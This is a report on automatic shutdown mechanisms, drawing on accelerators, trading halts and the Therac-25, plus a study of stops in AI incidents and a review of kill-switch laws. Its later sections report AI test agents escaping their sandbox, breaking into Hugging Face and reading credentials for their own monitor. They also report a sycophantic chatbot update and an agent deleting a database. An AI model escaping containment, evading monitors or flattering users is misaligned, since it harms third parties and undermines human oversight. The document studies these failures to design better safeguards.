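Each of the two proton beams in CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) can carry more than 300 megajoules of energy, enough to wreck the magnets that steer it. Nearly 4,000 monitors around the ring measure particles that escape from the beams. If the reading at any monitor passes a threshold, magnets divert the whole beam into a large graphite block. This takes about three turns of the ring, or less than a third of a millisecond.

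In July 2010, operators began to see sudden, brief beam losses at places where nothing seemed to be wrong. They called the cause "unidentified falling objects" and later concluded that dust specks, some only micrometres across, were falling into the beam. The designers had largely not foreseen this failure mode, but the monitors still dumped the beam more than 30 times because of it in 2010 and 2011, before anyone understood it well.

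Most of these dumps were probably unnecessary. Thousands of smaller dust events passed without harm. Each dump takes hours away from research because operators have to refill the ring and accelerate a new beam. In 2011, CERN's engineers raised many of the thresholds. When they increased the beam energy in 2015, they went further and accepted that dust would occasionally warm a magnet enough to stop it superconducting, because these recoveries disrupted research less than constant false trips.

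The monitors could protect the machine without identifying the dust, but the engineers had to study it before they could safely relax the thresholds. Diagnosing the cause of a trip can reduce the disruption from the next one, even if the diagnosis takes months.

### The accident the protection did not cover

The worst accident at the LHC happened on 19 September 2008, with no beam in the machine. CERN was testing the magnets at high current when a faulty joint between two of them gave way, and an electric arc burned through the helium enclosure. Sakharov recounts that several tonnes of helium escaped into the tunnel and that the event caused extensive damage. The collider did not run again until November 2009.

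There was no beam for the beam monitors to measure. A separate system protected the magnets by cutting the current when one stopped superconducting, but it was not sensitive enough to detect a small rise in the resistance of a joint. CERN later installed sensors that could detect such a rise.

The next layer, the relief valves, was also too weak. Sakharov notes that the helium flowed out much faster than in the "maximum credible incident" of an earlier risk analysis. The valves were sized for the smaller flow and could not release the pressure quickly enough, so it pushed heavy magnets off their supports. A relief valve responds to pressure whatever the cause, but its designers must choose its size, and here they relied on a list of accidents that turned out to be incomplete.

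The designers had missed the failure modes behind both events. The dust increased a quantity that the monitors already measured, at a rate they could handle, but the joint caused damage through a quantity that nobody measured closely enough.

### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

Exchanges halt trading when prices move sharply, to give buyers and sellers time to think. On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by several per cent within minutes. At 2:45:28 p.m., the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically paused trading in its main futures contract on the S&P 500 share index for five seconds.

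The exchange's software triggers such a pause when it calculates that a chain of stop-loss orders would push the price outside a set range. A stop-loss order turns into a sale once the price falls to a certain level, so each sale can set off the next. Like Auto GCAS, the software predicts a dangerous state and acts before it occurs.

When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise, before the cause of the crash was known. The two US market regulators published their joint explanation almost five months later, on 30 September. They put much of the blame on an automated program that sold $4.1 billion of the contracts without regard to price. That explanation remained in dispute, and in 2015 US prosecutors charged a trader in London, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash through deceptive orders.

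The pause covered only the futures market. In the minutes around it, many individual shares kept collapsing as traders withdrew their offers to buy. The regulators counted more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 shares and funds, at prices at least 60% away from their prices a few minutes earlier. Some shares sold for a cent, and the exchanges later cancelled these trades. A separate breaker for the whole stock market did not trip because it required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, which fell a little over 9%.

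A single case is also limited evidence that the pause caused the recovery. The connection is plausible, though, because the regulators found that selling pressure eased and buyers returned during the five-second pause.

### When halts spread

After 2010, US regulators introduced five-minute trading halts for individual shares and funds. Prices fell sharply at the opening on 24 August 2015, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) counted 1,278 halts in 471 shares and funds that day.

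Many of the halts were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and normally trade close to the basket's value. Professional traders keep the two prices close by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. When some of the shares were halted or had not yet opened, these traders could not tell what a fund was worth or offset their risk, so they pulled back from trading. The funds' prices then fell far below the value of the shares they held, which triggered more halts. Each halt followed its rule, but together they made other prices less reliable, which is the kind of interaction Leveson and Perrow warn about.

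China's experience was worse. On 4 January 2016, its stock exchanges introduced a breaker that paused all trading for 15 minutes if the main index fell 5% and, if it fell 7%, closed the market for the rest of the day. It did both on its first day. On 7 January it closed the market again, within half an hour of the opening, and the regulator suspended the scheme that evening.

On both days, the index's loss grew from 5% to 7% within minutes of trading resuming. Investors knew that a further fall of two percentage points would prevent them from selling until the next day, so they had a reason to sell at once.

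### Do traders rush ahead of a halt?

Economists call this the magnet effect. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the theory in 1994, and Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing developed it in a 2024 paper on the "dark side" of circuit breakers. In the 2024 model, as the price nears the threshold, investors who don't want to be stuck with shares during a halt sell early. Their selling lowers the price and makes it more volatile, so the breaker raises the chance that the market reaches the threshold.

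The evidence from real markets is mixed. David Abad and Roberto Pascual studied price limits on the Spanish stock exchange, where reaching a limit triggers a short auction, and found no magnet effect. The US market-wide circuit breaker halted trading on four days in March 2020, and a working group of exchanges and trading firms found no significant sign that traders had rushed towards it.

The design of the circuit breaker probably matters. The US breaker pauses trading for 15 minutes after a 7% fall and again after 13%, and closes the market only after 20%. When trading resumed after a pause in March 2020, the next threshold was six points away and would have triggered only another short pause. In China, trading resumed only two points from a threshold that closed the market for the rest of the day. But China's market had also been falling for months and had far more small investors, so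 the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the thresholds.

### Knight Capital's missing trip

Exchange halts protect the market, not the firm whose software has gone wrong. Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The SEC's order against the firm gives the details.

Knight had installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the exchanges, but not on the eighth. The new code reused an old switch, which on the eighth server activated a function Knight had stopped using years earlier. That function kept sending orders even though earlier ones had already been filled. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

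Staff tried to find the cause while the system kept trading. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers that were working correctly, so those servers began to malfunction in the same way. The wrong diagnosis increased the harm, as wrong diagnoses did in some of the simulated chemical plants.

An outcome-triggered shutdown would not have needed the diagnosis. At an average loss of roughly $10 million a minute, a trip within one minute would have saved most of the money. The necessary measurements were simple. Knight could have compared the orders leaving its system with those coming in, or blocked further orders when its holdings grew too large. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop any orders. An internal system also sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody treated them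 as alarms.

### How far these records apply to AI

Aircraft, cars and accelerators have a measurable quantity that indicates danger, such as seconds to impact or particles lost from a beam. An AI agent's payments also have such a quantity, as Knight's orders did, but a chatbot's advice does not. Sakharov warns that even at the LHC, engineers cannot in general reduce safety to separate limits on a few quantities, because the order of events, human actions and links between subsystems also matter.

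The right response is also known in advance for the physical systems. Pulling up is nearly always right for an aircraft about to hit the ground, and dumping an accelerator's beam harms nobody. A trading halt is less clearly safe, since it stops people from selling when they need to. Halting an AI agent can be as safe as dumping a beam, or it can carry risks as a trading halt does.

The largest difference is whether the source of danger adapts to the protection. Mountains do not change in response to Auto GCAS, nor does dust in response to an accelerator's monitors. Pilots and drivers may take more risks, but they do not want to crash. Traders know the thresholds, gain from acting before others do, and change their behaviour as soon as the rules change. Exchanges are therefore the closest parallel to AI agents that can read about their limits or learn from having been halted during training.

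If the paying agent learns that its service will halt it at $20,000, it might rush, as investors did in Shanghai, to send the payments it considers most important, or split them among several accounts to stay below the limit. Its owner could keep the threshold secret, which an exchange can hardly do, but an agent that runs every day may discover it by trial and error.

The Chinese breaker also suggests that staged limits should be set well apart. If the service pauses the agent for a review at $19,000 and stops it for the day at $20,000, an agent that resumes with a backlog of invoices will probably reach the second limit at once. A pause at $10,000 would leave more room. Companies that run many connected agents should also test what happens when several halt together, because agents that wait for one another's results could halt one after another, as the funds did in August 2015.

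## How often harmful AI systems were stopped, and what the law requires

AI systems have no service records as good as those of aircraft or accelerators. The nearest substitute is the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near harms maintained by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative. Perez studied 1,213 of its incidents and found that in about 80% of them nothing stopped the system. Perez also examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain a binding rule on stopping a system.

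### How Perez counted the stops

Perez used the May 2026 version of the database, which held 1,480 incidents. Perez developed the coding rules on 80 of them, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently code the other 1,400. Both models were given the same summary and reports for each incident, and coded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been possible. AI was incidental in 187 incidents, which left 1,213.

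To count as a stop, a response had to interrupt the system's use, so an apology, a lawsuit or a later patch did not qualify. This line is hard to draw. For example, Perez counts Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after a fatal crash in 2018, but does not count a shopping mall's withdrawal of its security robots within days of one hitting a child. A stop such as Uber's can only limit further harm, as a daily spending cap does.

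The models' answers matched for 91% of incidents on whether AI was central, 80% on what stopped the system, and 60% on whether a stop was possible. Some of that agreement is due to chance, because most incidents had no stop. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32 for the three judgements. These scores are modest, although kappa tends to understate agreement when most cases fall into one category.

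Perez personally settled the two models' disagreements about autonomous systems and physical harm, and used six written rules to settle many of the others. For the rest, Perez chose the answer that least supported the argument that harmful AI usually isn't stopped. Perez registered this procedure before applying it to the full set, but after both models had finished and Perez had reviewed their disagreements on 200 incidents.

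Both models can also make the same mistake. Perez rechecked 24 incidents that they had coded the same way, chosen mainly from the harder ones, and corrected five. The main result is still fairly robust. Nothing stopped the system in 83% of the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, and the overall figure rises to 86% if the disputed cases are coded the other way.

### What stopped the systems

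| What stopped the system | Incidents |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 972 |
| A decision by a company or other private institution | 76 |
| An order from an agency or government | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cutoff by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical cutoff inside the system, in real time | 32 |

The technical cutoffs are the group most likely to include outcome-triggered shutdowns. They account for 13% of the stops and less than 3% of all incidents.

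These figures do not show that automatic shutdown rarely works, and they can't be used to calculate its probability of failure on demand. The database accepts near harms, so it can record a success, but Perez acknowledges that quiet successes are less likely to reach it. Suppose 1,000 AI systems enter a dangerous state and a trip halts 900 of them in time. If the press reports all 100 failures but only one success in 50, the database will contain 18 stops and 100 incidents without a stop. A trip that works 90% of the time would then seem to work about 15% of the time.

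More autonomous systems were more likely to be stopped: 18% of tools that only produce an output, 23% of systems that assist a human decision, and 32% of those that act over several steps with little supervision. Institutions may be warier of autonomous machines, or the machines may be more dangerous, and Perez's data cannot separate these explanations. The two models' labels also matched less often on how autonomous a system was than on what stopped it. Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted a stop.

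### Missing authority and missing technology

Perez found no incident in which a stop was impossible even in principle. In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, one was available but nobody used it. In another 506, the technology existed but nobody had the legal or institutional authority to use it or require its use. In the remaining 126, someone would have had to build the technology.

| Type of harm or system | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share with authority missing |
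| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| System that only produces an output | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| System that assists a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Autonomous system | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The overall share of 80% depends heavily on one coding rule, which attributes harm from AI-generated media spread through platforms, such as deepfakes, to a lack of authority. Perez argues that these cases mainly lacked a legal duty to remove the material and a remedy that works across borders. But Perez also accepts that nobody can reliably screen such material in advance, so another researcher might class many of these cases as technical.

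Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases. If all 249 were technical, the share of cases with authority missing would fall from 80% to 41%. If Perez had excluded them, it would be 67%. Perez ran a narrower test, reversing only the 78 cases in which the rule settled a disagreement, and got a share of 68% to 77%. The claim that stopping AI is mostly a legal problem is therefore weaker than the 80% figure suggests.

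The opposite pattern for physical harm and autonomous systems does not depend on that rule, but it is based on few cases. The 30 autonomous systems without the necessary technology include 15 vehicles, eight robots and only six software agents, so they provide little evidence about an agent that pays invoices.

"Missing technology" can also mean that a machine was able to stop but did not detect the danger in time. This was true of both of Perez's examples, the mall robot and a Tesla that drove under a white trailer its cameras had not distinguished from the bright sky. Another 18 of the 51 technical gaps in cases of physical harm involved chatbots and similar systems, mostly where the harm was self-harm or came from bad medical advice. A stop button would have helped only if someone or something had recognized that the conversation was dangerous.

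Perez did not record whether the people who stopped a system had first identified the cause, so the study can't be used to compare outcome-triggered shutdown with cause-specific monitoring. Some of the stops in it did come before a diagnosis. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, days after a second crash and before any finding of cause. Such cases show that institutions can act without a diagnosis, but not how often they do or how much harm they prevent by doing so.

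### Article 14 and the other binding rules

The best-known legal requirement is Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers must build these systems so that the people overseeing them can "interrupt the system through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 14 requires only one of a protection layer's three parts, the device that stops the system. It leaves a person to detect the problem and decide whether to stop the system. It does not define a safe state or specify when the person must use the device, and no public authority can order anyone to use it.

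Article 26 does have a trigger. A company using a high-risk system must suspend it if there is reason to think it may present a risk even when used as instructed. Perez points out that the company has to decide whether the risk exists under instructions the provider wrote, often with no independent way to find out.

Perez's seven instruments contain these main stopping rules:

| Rule | Trigger | Who acts |
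| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | None; the overseer decides | The overseer interrupts the system |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Reason to think the system presents a risk | The company using it suspends its own use |
| South Korea, informatization law | Imminent harm to life or body | Any central agency can request a shutdown |
| South Korea, AI law | An investigation finds a breach of the law | The science minister orders the company to end the breach |
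| Vietnam, AI law | A serious incident | The developer or provider fixes, suspends or recalls the system; an agency can also require suspension or recall |
| China, generative AI rules (2023) | Illegal content, or a refusal to correct violations | The provider stops generating the content; regulators can suspend the service |
| China, rules for human-like chatbots (2026) | A major security threat, or a refusal to correct violations | The provider limits or stops the service; regulators can order it to stop |
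| California, AI Transparency Act | A licensee removes the system's ability to label its output | The developer revokes the licence within 96 hours |

South Korea's informatization law comes closest to a legal version of an outcome trigger, because an agency can request a shutdown when harm to life is imminent, whatever the cause. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the minister can only recommend that companies build the shutdown function, so an agency might request a shutdown that nobody is able to carry out. California's rule, by contrast, applies to one specific violation and leaves the system running for everyone else.

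Of the forty instruments, only the EU AI Act names a safe state, and none specifies who may restart a system or on what evidence. The grounding of the 737 MAX, by contrast, had both a safe state and conditions for restart. The order let aircraft already in the air complete their flights, and airlines could fly each aircraft again only after making specified corrections. The agency required proof that the risk was gone before restart, but did not require the accident investigation to be finished.

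The other 33 instruments either do not cover stopping an AI system or cover it without legal force. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to report critical safety incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. Neither law lets the office that receives the report halt the model. The safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI describe when the companies would delay development or withhold a release, but do not commit them to maintaining the ability to stop a model already in use.

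### American bills and California's order

The AI Kill Switch Act (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would go further than existing American law. It covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a system whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing. They would have to be able to stop the system from running, cut off its users and shut it down.

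The secretary of homeland security could order such measures after determining that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

- The system's unintended conduct killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
- Someone or something sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism.
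- The system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The trigger based on deaths and damage applies regardless of cause, but it acts very late. Concealment and unintended goals can be discovered before anyone is hurt, but officials would first have to work out what the system was hiding or pursuing. The bill also calls for the secretary to consider milder measures, such as slowing the system down, when there is a credible risk of an incident. The emergency order requires that an incident has already happened.

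The bill's definitions exclude incidents during structured testing. OpenAI's agents were under test when they broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, so it is unclear whether the bill would have covered that attack. After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records and confirm that it had complied. An appeal would not suspend the order, and a company that defied it could owe $20 million a day. The bill sets no conditions for restarting the system and does not require regular tests of the switch.

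A separate proposal, the AI Emergency Button Act, would let companies decide whether to press the button. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Senator John Kennedy tried on 16 September to pass it without a full vote, but Senator Rand Paul objected. Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced a House bill of the same name eight days later. The Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The secretary could act before any harm occurred, but someone would still have to predict the catastrophe. None of these bills had become law by early December 2026.

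California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have required a shutdown capability, and returned to the idea in an executive order on 18 September 2026. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* explains that the order gave state agencies until 16 November to recommend whether the law should require a shutdown switch, which the order itself does not do. The agencies also had to consider whether independent experts should keep checking that the switch works, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. Such checks would improve on the federal bill, because an untested switch can fail unnoticed.

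Another Californian bill, the PAUSE Act, came closer to a complete outcome-triggered rule but was not enacted. If a user of a companion chatbot made two credible expressions of crisis within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stop replying until a human moderator had reviewed the situation and decided what to do. The bill therefore had a measurable trigger, an automatic halt and a condition for restarting, and none depended on why the user was in distress. However, stopping replies might not be safe for someone in crisis, and the moderator would have worked for the chatbot's operator.

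### The case for a mandatory switch

The simplest argument for legally requiring a shutdown switch is that companies may not have a working one otherwise. A supporter quoted by the office of Congressman Ted Lieu, one of the House bill's sponsors, says no law guarantees that developers of the most powerful models can shut them down. Perez's results for autonomous systems also support a duty to build this capability, because an order to stop is useless if nobody can carry it out.

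In a survey by the software company Kiteworks of 459 security and compliance professionals, 79% worked at organizations without a tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. Some of those organizations may have a switch they have never tested, but by the standards of chemical engineering they could not claim much risk reduction for it.

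Darren Guccione, who runs the security company Keeper Security, told ITPro that a legal standard would replace trust in vendors' claims with trust in controls that customers can verify. But a law that only required a shutdown switch would not let customers verify how quickly the switch works or what state it leaves the system in.

### Is there a single plug to pull?

Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the House bill would require each developer to disable its own models. Copies that other people run from downloaded weights could continue running. Critics object that AI runs in too many places for anyone to switch it off. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jason Rebholz of the security company Evoke Security compares the idea to shutting down the internet globally. This is a good argument against a universal switch, which the bill does not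 propose.

Even a single agent has several plugs. Perez lists six places to halt one, each of which leaves something running or undone:

| Where to stop the agent | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- |
| The model's output | Instructions already issued may still take effect |
| The agent's access to a tool | The agent may find another tool or route |
| The server that runs the agent's program | Someone can start the program elsewhere |
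| The servers that run the model | The program continues, with some actions already under way |
| The computer chips | Existing export controls cover buying chips, not running them |
| The power supply | Logs may be lost, and outside effects remain |

No law in force covers the servers, the chips or the power supply, and none coordinates a halt at several of these places.

### Who may press it, and what else stops

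Kennedy's bill gives the decision to shut down a system to the developer, which knows the system best but loses money by stopping it. The House bill lets the government overrule the developer, but officials may depend on the developer for evidence. IT Brew asks whether the vendor or the customer's head of technology should decide when the AI is built into office software.

Under EU law, the company with the duty to act may not be the one able to do so. A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's legal duties for it, although the original developer may still run the underlying model. Perez proposes that whoever controls each stopping point should have to keep a working switch there, and that a regulator should be able to order its use in an emergency. An automatic trip avoids some of this dispute because the parties have to agree on its limit before an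 emergency.

A switch on a widely used model would also stop many harmless activities. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that customers' work could be disrupted overnight, and Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Small firms are especially exposed because they often depend on the same few models, which makes the switch a possible common-cause failure for them. Under the House bill, the secretary would consider graduated measures, including moving to a backup or an earlier version of the system, which partly addresses this problem. Perez would also require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service without the AI.

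People can misuse a switch too. One British train operator recorded 219 deliberate false uses of its emergency alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay. Railways have limited the damage by changing the alarm so that, on current carriages, it applies the brakes only if the train is at a platform. Between stations it alerts the driver, who can continue to a place where passengers can get off safely.

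An attacker who could imitate an authorized person might shut down a hospital's AI system or a competitor's. Perez therefore wants the shutdown mechanism to check who sent a stop command and whether that person is authorized to give it. The agent should have no part in that check and no way to disable the switch. These checks reduce false trips, but they can delay or block a necessary shutdown, for example when the only person with the right credentials is asleep.

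Under some proposals, an AI system would stop unless someone renewed its permission to run. Perez describes designs for AI chips that would need regular authorization, and Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends giving agents credentials that expire after a set time. As long as renewal is not automatic, the system would stop even if its overseer failed to act, but it could still do harm until its permission expired.

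## Cases in which the stop was missing, overruled or too late

Perez counted how often something stopped a harmful AI system. Reports on single cases show the order of events, including when people could first have noticed the danger and what they did next, but they can't give a rate. In the 1980s, a radiation machine without a fast, independent cutoff gave six patients massive overdoses. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alarm, and agents being tested broke into another company's systems two weeks later. The other two cases are a ChatGPT update whose harm OpenAI did not measure and a coding agent that deleted a company's database in nine seconds.

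### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, sold hospitals the Therac-25, a radiation machine for treating cancer. Eleven hospitals installed one, and six patients received massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the events from lawsuits and regulators' files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

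The machine could treat a patient with electrons or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam about 100 times as strong as the one used for electron treatment at a target, and a filter evened out and weakened the X-rays that came out. A turntable moved the target and filter into place. If the strong beam came on while the turntable was in another position, the patient received far too much radiation.

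The older Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks, which block an action until certain conditions hold, and separate circuits that monitored the beam. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. Its 1983 safety analysis excluded software errors and put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the figure.

In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays, then corrected it to "e" for electrons within about eight seconds. The software was still setting the machine's magnets and missed part of the change. The turntable moved to the electron position, but the beam kept its X-ray settings.

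The machine cut off the beam after about 0.3 seconds and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the operator's manual did not explain. It also displayed a dose of only 6 units, out of 202 requested, probably because the radiation had overwhelmed the dose sensors. The operator was used to harmless stops, so she pressed "P" to proceed. A second burst hit the patient as he was getting up from the table. He died five months later.

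Leveson and Turner report that later simulations estimated the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, compared with the prescribed 180. If the beam delivered that evenly over 0.3 seconds, the patient received the prescribed dose in about three milliseconds. No person could have reacted in that time. The automatic cutoff was also too slow, because its software required three high readings in a row. After the accidents, AECL added a hardware circuit that cuts off the beam after a single high pulse, whatever the cause.

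### Resuming with one key

The Therac-25 could stop with either a "suspend", which required the operator to reset the whole machine, or a "pause", which let the operator resume by pressing one key, up to five times, without finding out what was wrong. Pauses were common, and a therapist at one clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days.

In July 1985, a Therac-25 radiation therapy machine in Hamilton, Ontario, paused during treatment and displayed "no dose". The operator tried four more times, with the same result. A technician from the manufacturer, AECL, later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads. In November, the Canadian regulator asked AECL to make the machine suspend treatment after a dose-rate malfunction. AECL instead reduced the number of times an operator could retry by pressing one key from five to three.

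Suspending treatment might have spared the Tyler patient the second burst, but would not have been enough on its own. Three weeks after that accident, another patient in Tyler received a single burst to the side of the face and died within a month.

### The same fault in the Therac-20

At the University of Chicago, a Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers up to three times a week when new students began to use it. After the accidents in Tyler, the physicist Frank Borger traced this to the same software fault that had killed patients on the Therac-25. The students triggered the fault by making unusual changes to the settings, but the Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the fault was only a nuisance.

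This comparison is unusually direct evidence for a protection layer that works whatever the cause, although the two machines also differed in other ways. Such a layer can also hide faults. The Therac-20's circuits worked so well that nobody investigated the fault, and AECL reused some of the machine's software in the Therac-25. A company needs to know why a protection layer has been tripping before it reuses the system without that layer.

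Looking for causes did not protect the Therac-25's patients nearly as well. After the Hamilton accident, AECL suspected a faulty switch but could not reproduce the fault. The company changed the switch design and told hospitals that its analysis indicated the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn that December, the hospital dismissed the possibility of an overdose partly because of this claim.

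The diagnosis in Tyler was correct. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could reproduce the malfunction, and AECL told hospitals to disable the key that moved the cursor up. But the last overdose, in Yakima in January 1987, had a different cause. A counter returned to zero on every 256th pass through part of the program, and the software then skipped its check of the turntable. According to AECL's quality manager, the changes planned after Tyler would have prevented this accident too, but AECL had not yet installed them.

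In February 1987, a US Food and Drug Administration official wrote that the agency could not possibly find every way the software in the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine might fail. The American and Canadian authorities then had the manufacturer, AECL, advise hospitals to stop routine treatment with the machine. AECL later added an independent sensor for the turntable's position. A consultant to the Hamilton clinic had recommended such a sensor in September 1985, before four of the six overdoses.

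Hardware backups today aren't necessarily independent of software. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written 30 years after the accidents, Leveson warns that software often controls the backups that remain.

### OpenAI's alert of 27 June

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Agents in the test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI wrote in a technical report that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

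OpenAI had several earlier chances to intervene:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Training and testing continued |
| 27 June | A security tool detected an agent scanning the internal network | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of an internal service that agents had overloaded | Staff fixed the weaknesses they had found, and tests resumed on 7 July |
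| 8 to 13 July | Agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off network access |
| 19 July | The security tool detected unusual requests | Staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |

The alert on 27 June was accurate. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that the agents were exchanging messages and using an internal service to move through the network. OpenAI does not explain why its staff let the run continue. Suspicious activity can easily seem normal during a hacking test, so tracing it to the test may have reassured them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* quotes the company admitting that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

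Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI interrupted its hacking tests in early July, but restarted them after fixing only the weaknesses it knew about. A day later, agents had reached the internet by another route. A shutdown triggered by any outside connection would not have required OpenAI to find every route first. It would have been hard to apply to all of OpenAI's research, because some of it needed internet access, but the company could have applied it to the hacking tests alone.

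### How Hugging Face stopped the intrusion

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported that the company had detected and responded to an intrusion by autonomous AI agents. The company did not yet know which model powered them, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. It could stop them without knowing this because cutting off an intruder's network access works whoever the intruder is.

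The stop still came late. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) dates the first recorded action to early on 9 July and the last to the afternoon of 13 July, after the security team had cut the network access. The agents took about 17,600 actions in those four and a half days.

The stop also protected only Hugging Face. OpenAI's tests continued for another six days, and agents went on to attack OpenAI's own infrastructure. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents might be responsible until 20 July.

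By then, OpenAI had already begun to stop the tests because of its own alert. To do so, staff needed to know which test was producing the suspicious activity, but not why the agents were doing it or whom else they had attacked. Because agents were still running about two hours and forty minutes after the alert on 19 July, they were able to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. An agent that obtained such credentials earlier might have been able to interfere with the tool, so the alarm was less independent of the agents than it should have been.

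### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to training, testing and its own use of coding agents. It estimates that the revised system would have given more than a day's warning before the breach. But it revised the system after the incident, so the estimate does not show how well the system would handle an unfamiliar failure. The extra day would have helped only if somebody had acted on the warning, and staff had already had two weeks' warning in June.

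The change in how staff must respond is therefore at least as important. OpenAI now expects the teams that receive an alert to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Previously, the test continued unless somebody decided to stop it. On 19 July, a pause after 30 minutes would have come about two hours before the agents read the stored secrets.

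The rule depends on what counts as a false alarm. In June, the responders knew that the activity was real but did not think it required a stop. Staff could make the same mistake by classing real but expected activity as a false alarm. OpenAI is writing criteria for which behaviours require escalation, including attempts to get around a boundary. These would leave less room for judgement, especially if a boundary violation led to a pause even when the agent's task was to hack something.

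Thirty minutes would have been short enough here, because the danger developed over days. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if the on-call staff do not respond. Axios reports that the company eventually aims to have "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". According to The Next Web (2026), OpenAI told two members of Congress in a letter on 2 September that its engineers were still building automated shutdown.

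Two outside organizations, METR and Redwood Research, also examined the incident, but OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI's own account is therefore the main source for the decision on 27 June and the response on 19 July.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please the user. It flattered people, and it could also confirm their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage them to act on impulse. Users reported that it supported delusions and destructive ideas, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025).

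OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that before release, the model generally did well on the company's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and no test before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval.

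An automatic rollback based on the same measurements would not have helped. People often like answers that agree with them, so approval could have risen as the advice got worse.

During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thinks probably made the model more agreeable. It then used similar ratings in the trial to help decide whether the model was ready. Users' preference for flattery could therefore distort both the model and the check on it, which makes this a common-cause failure.

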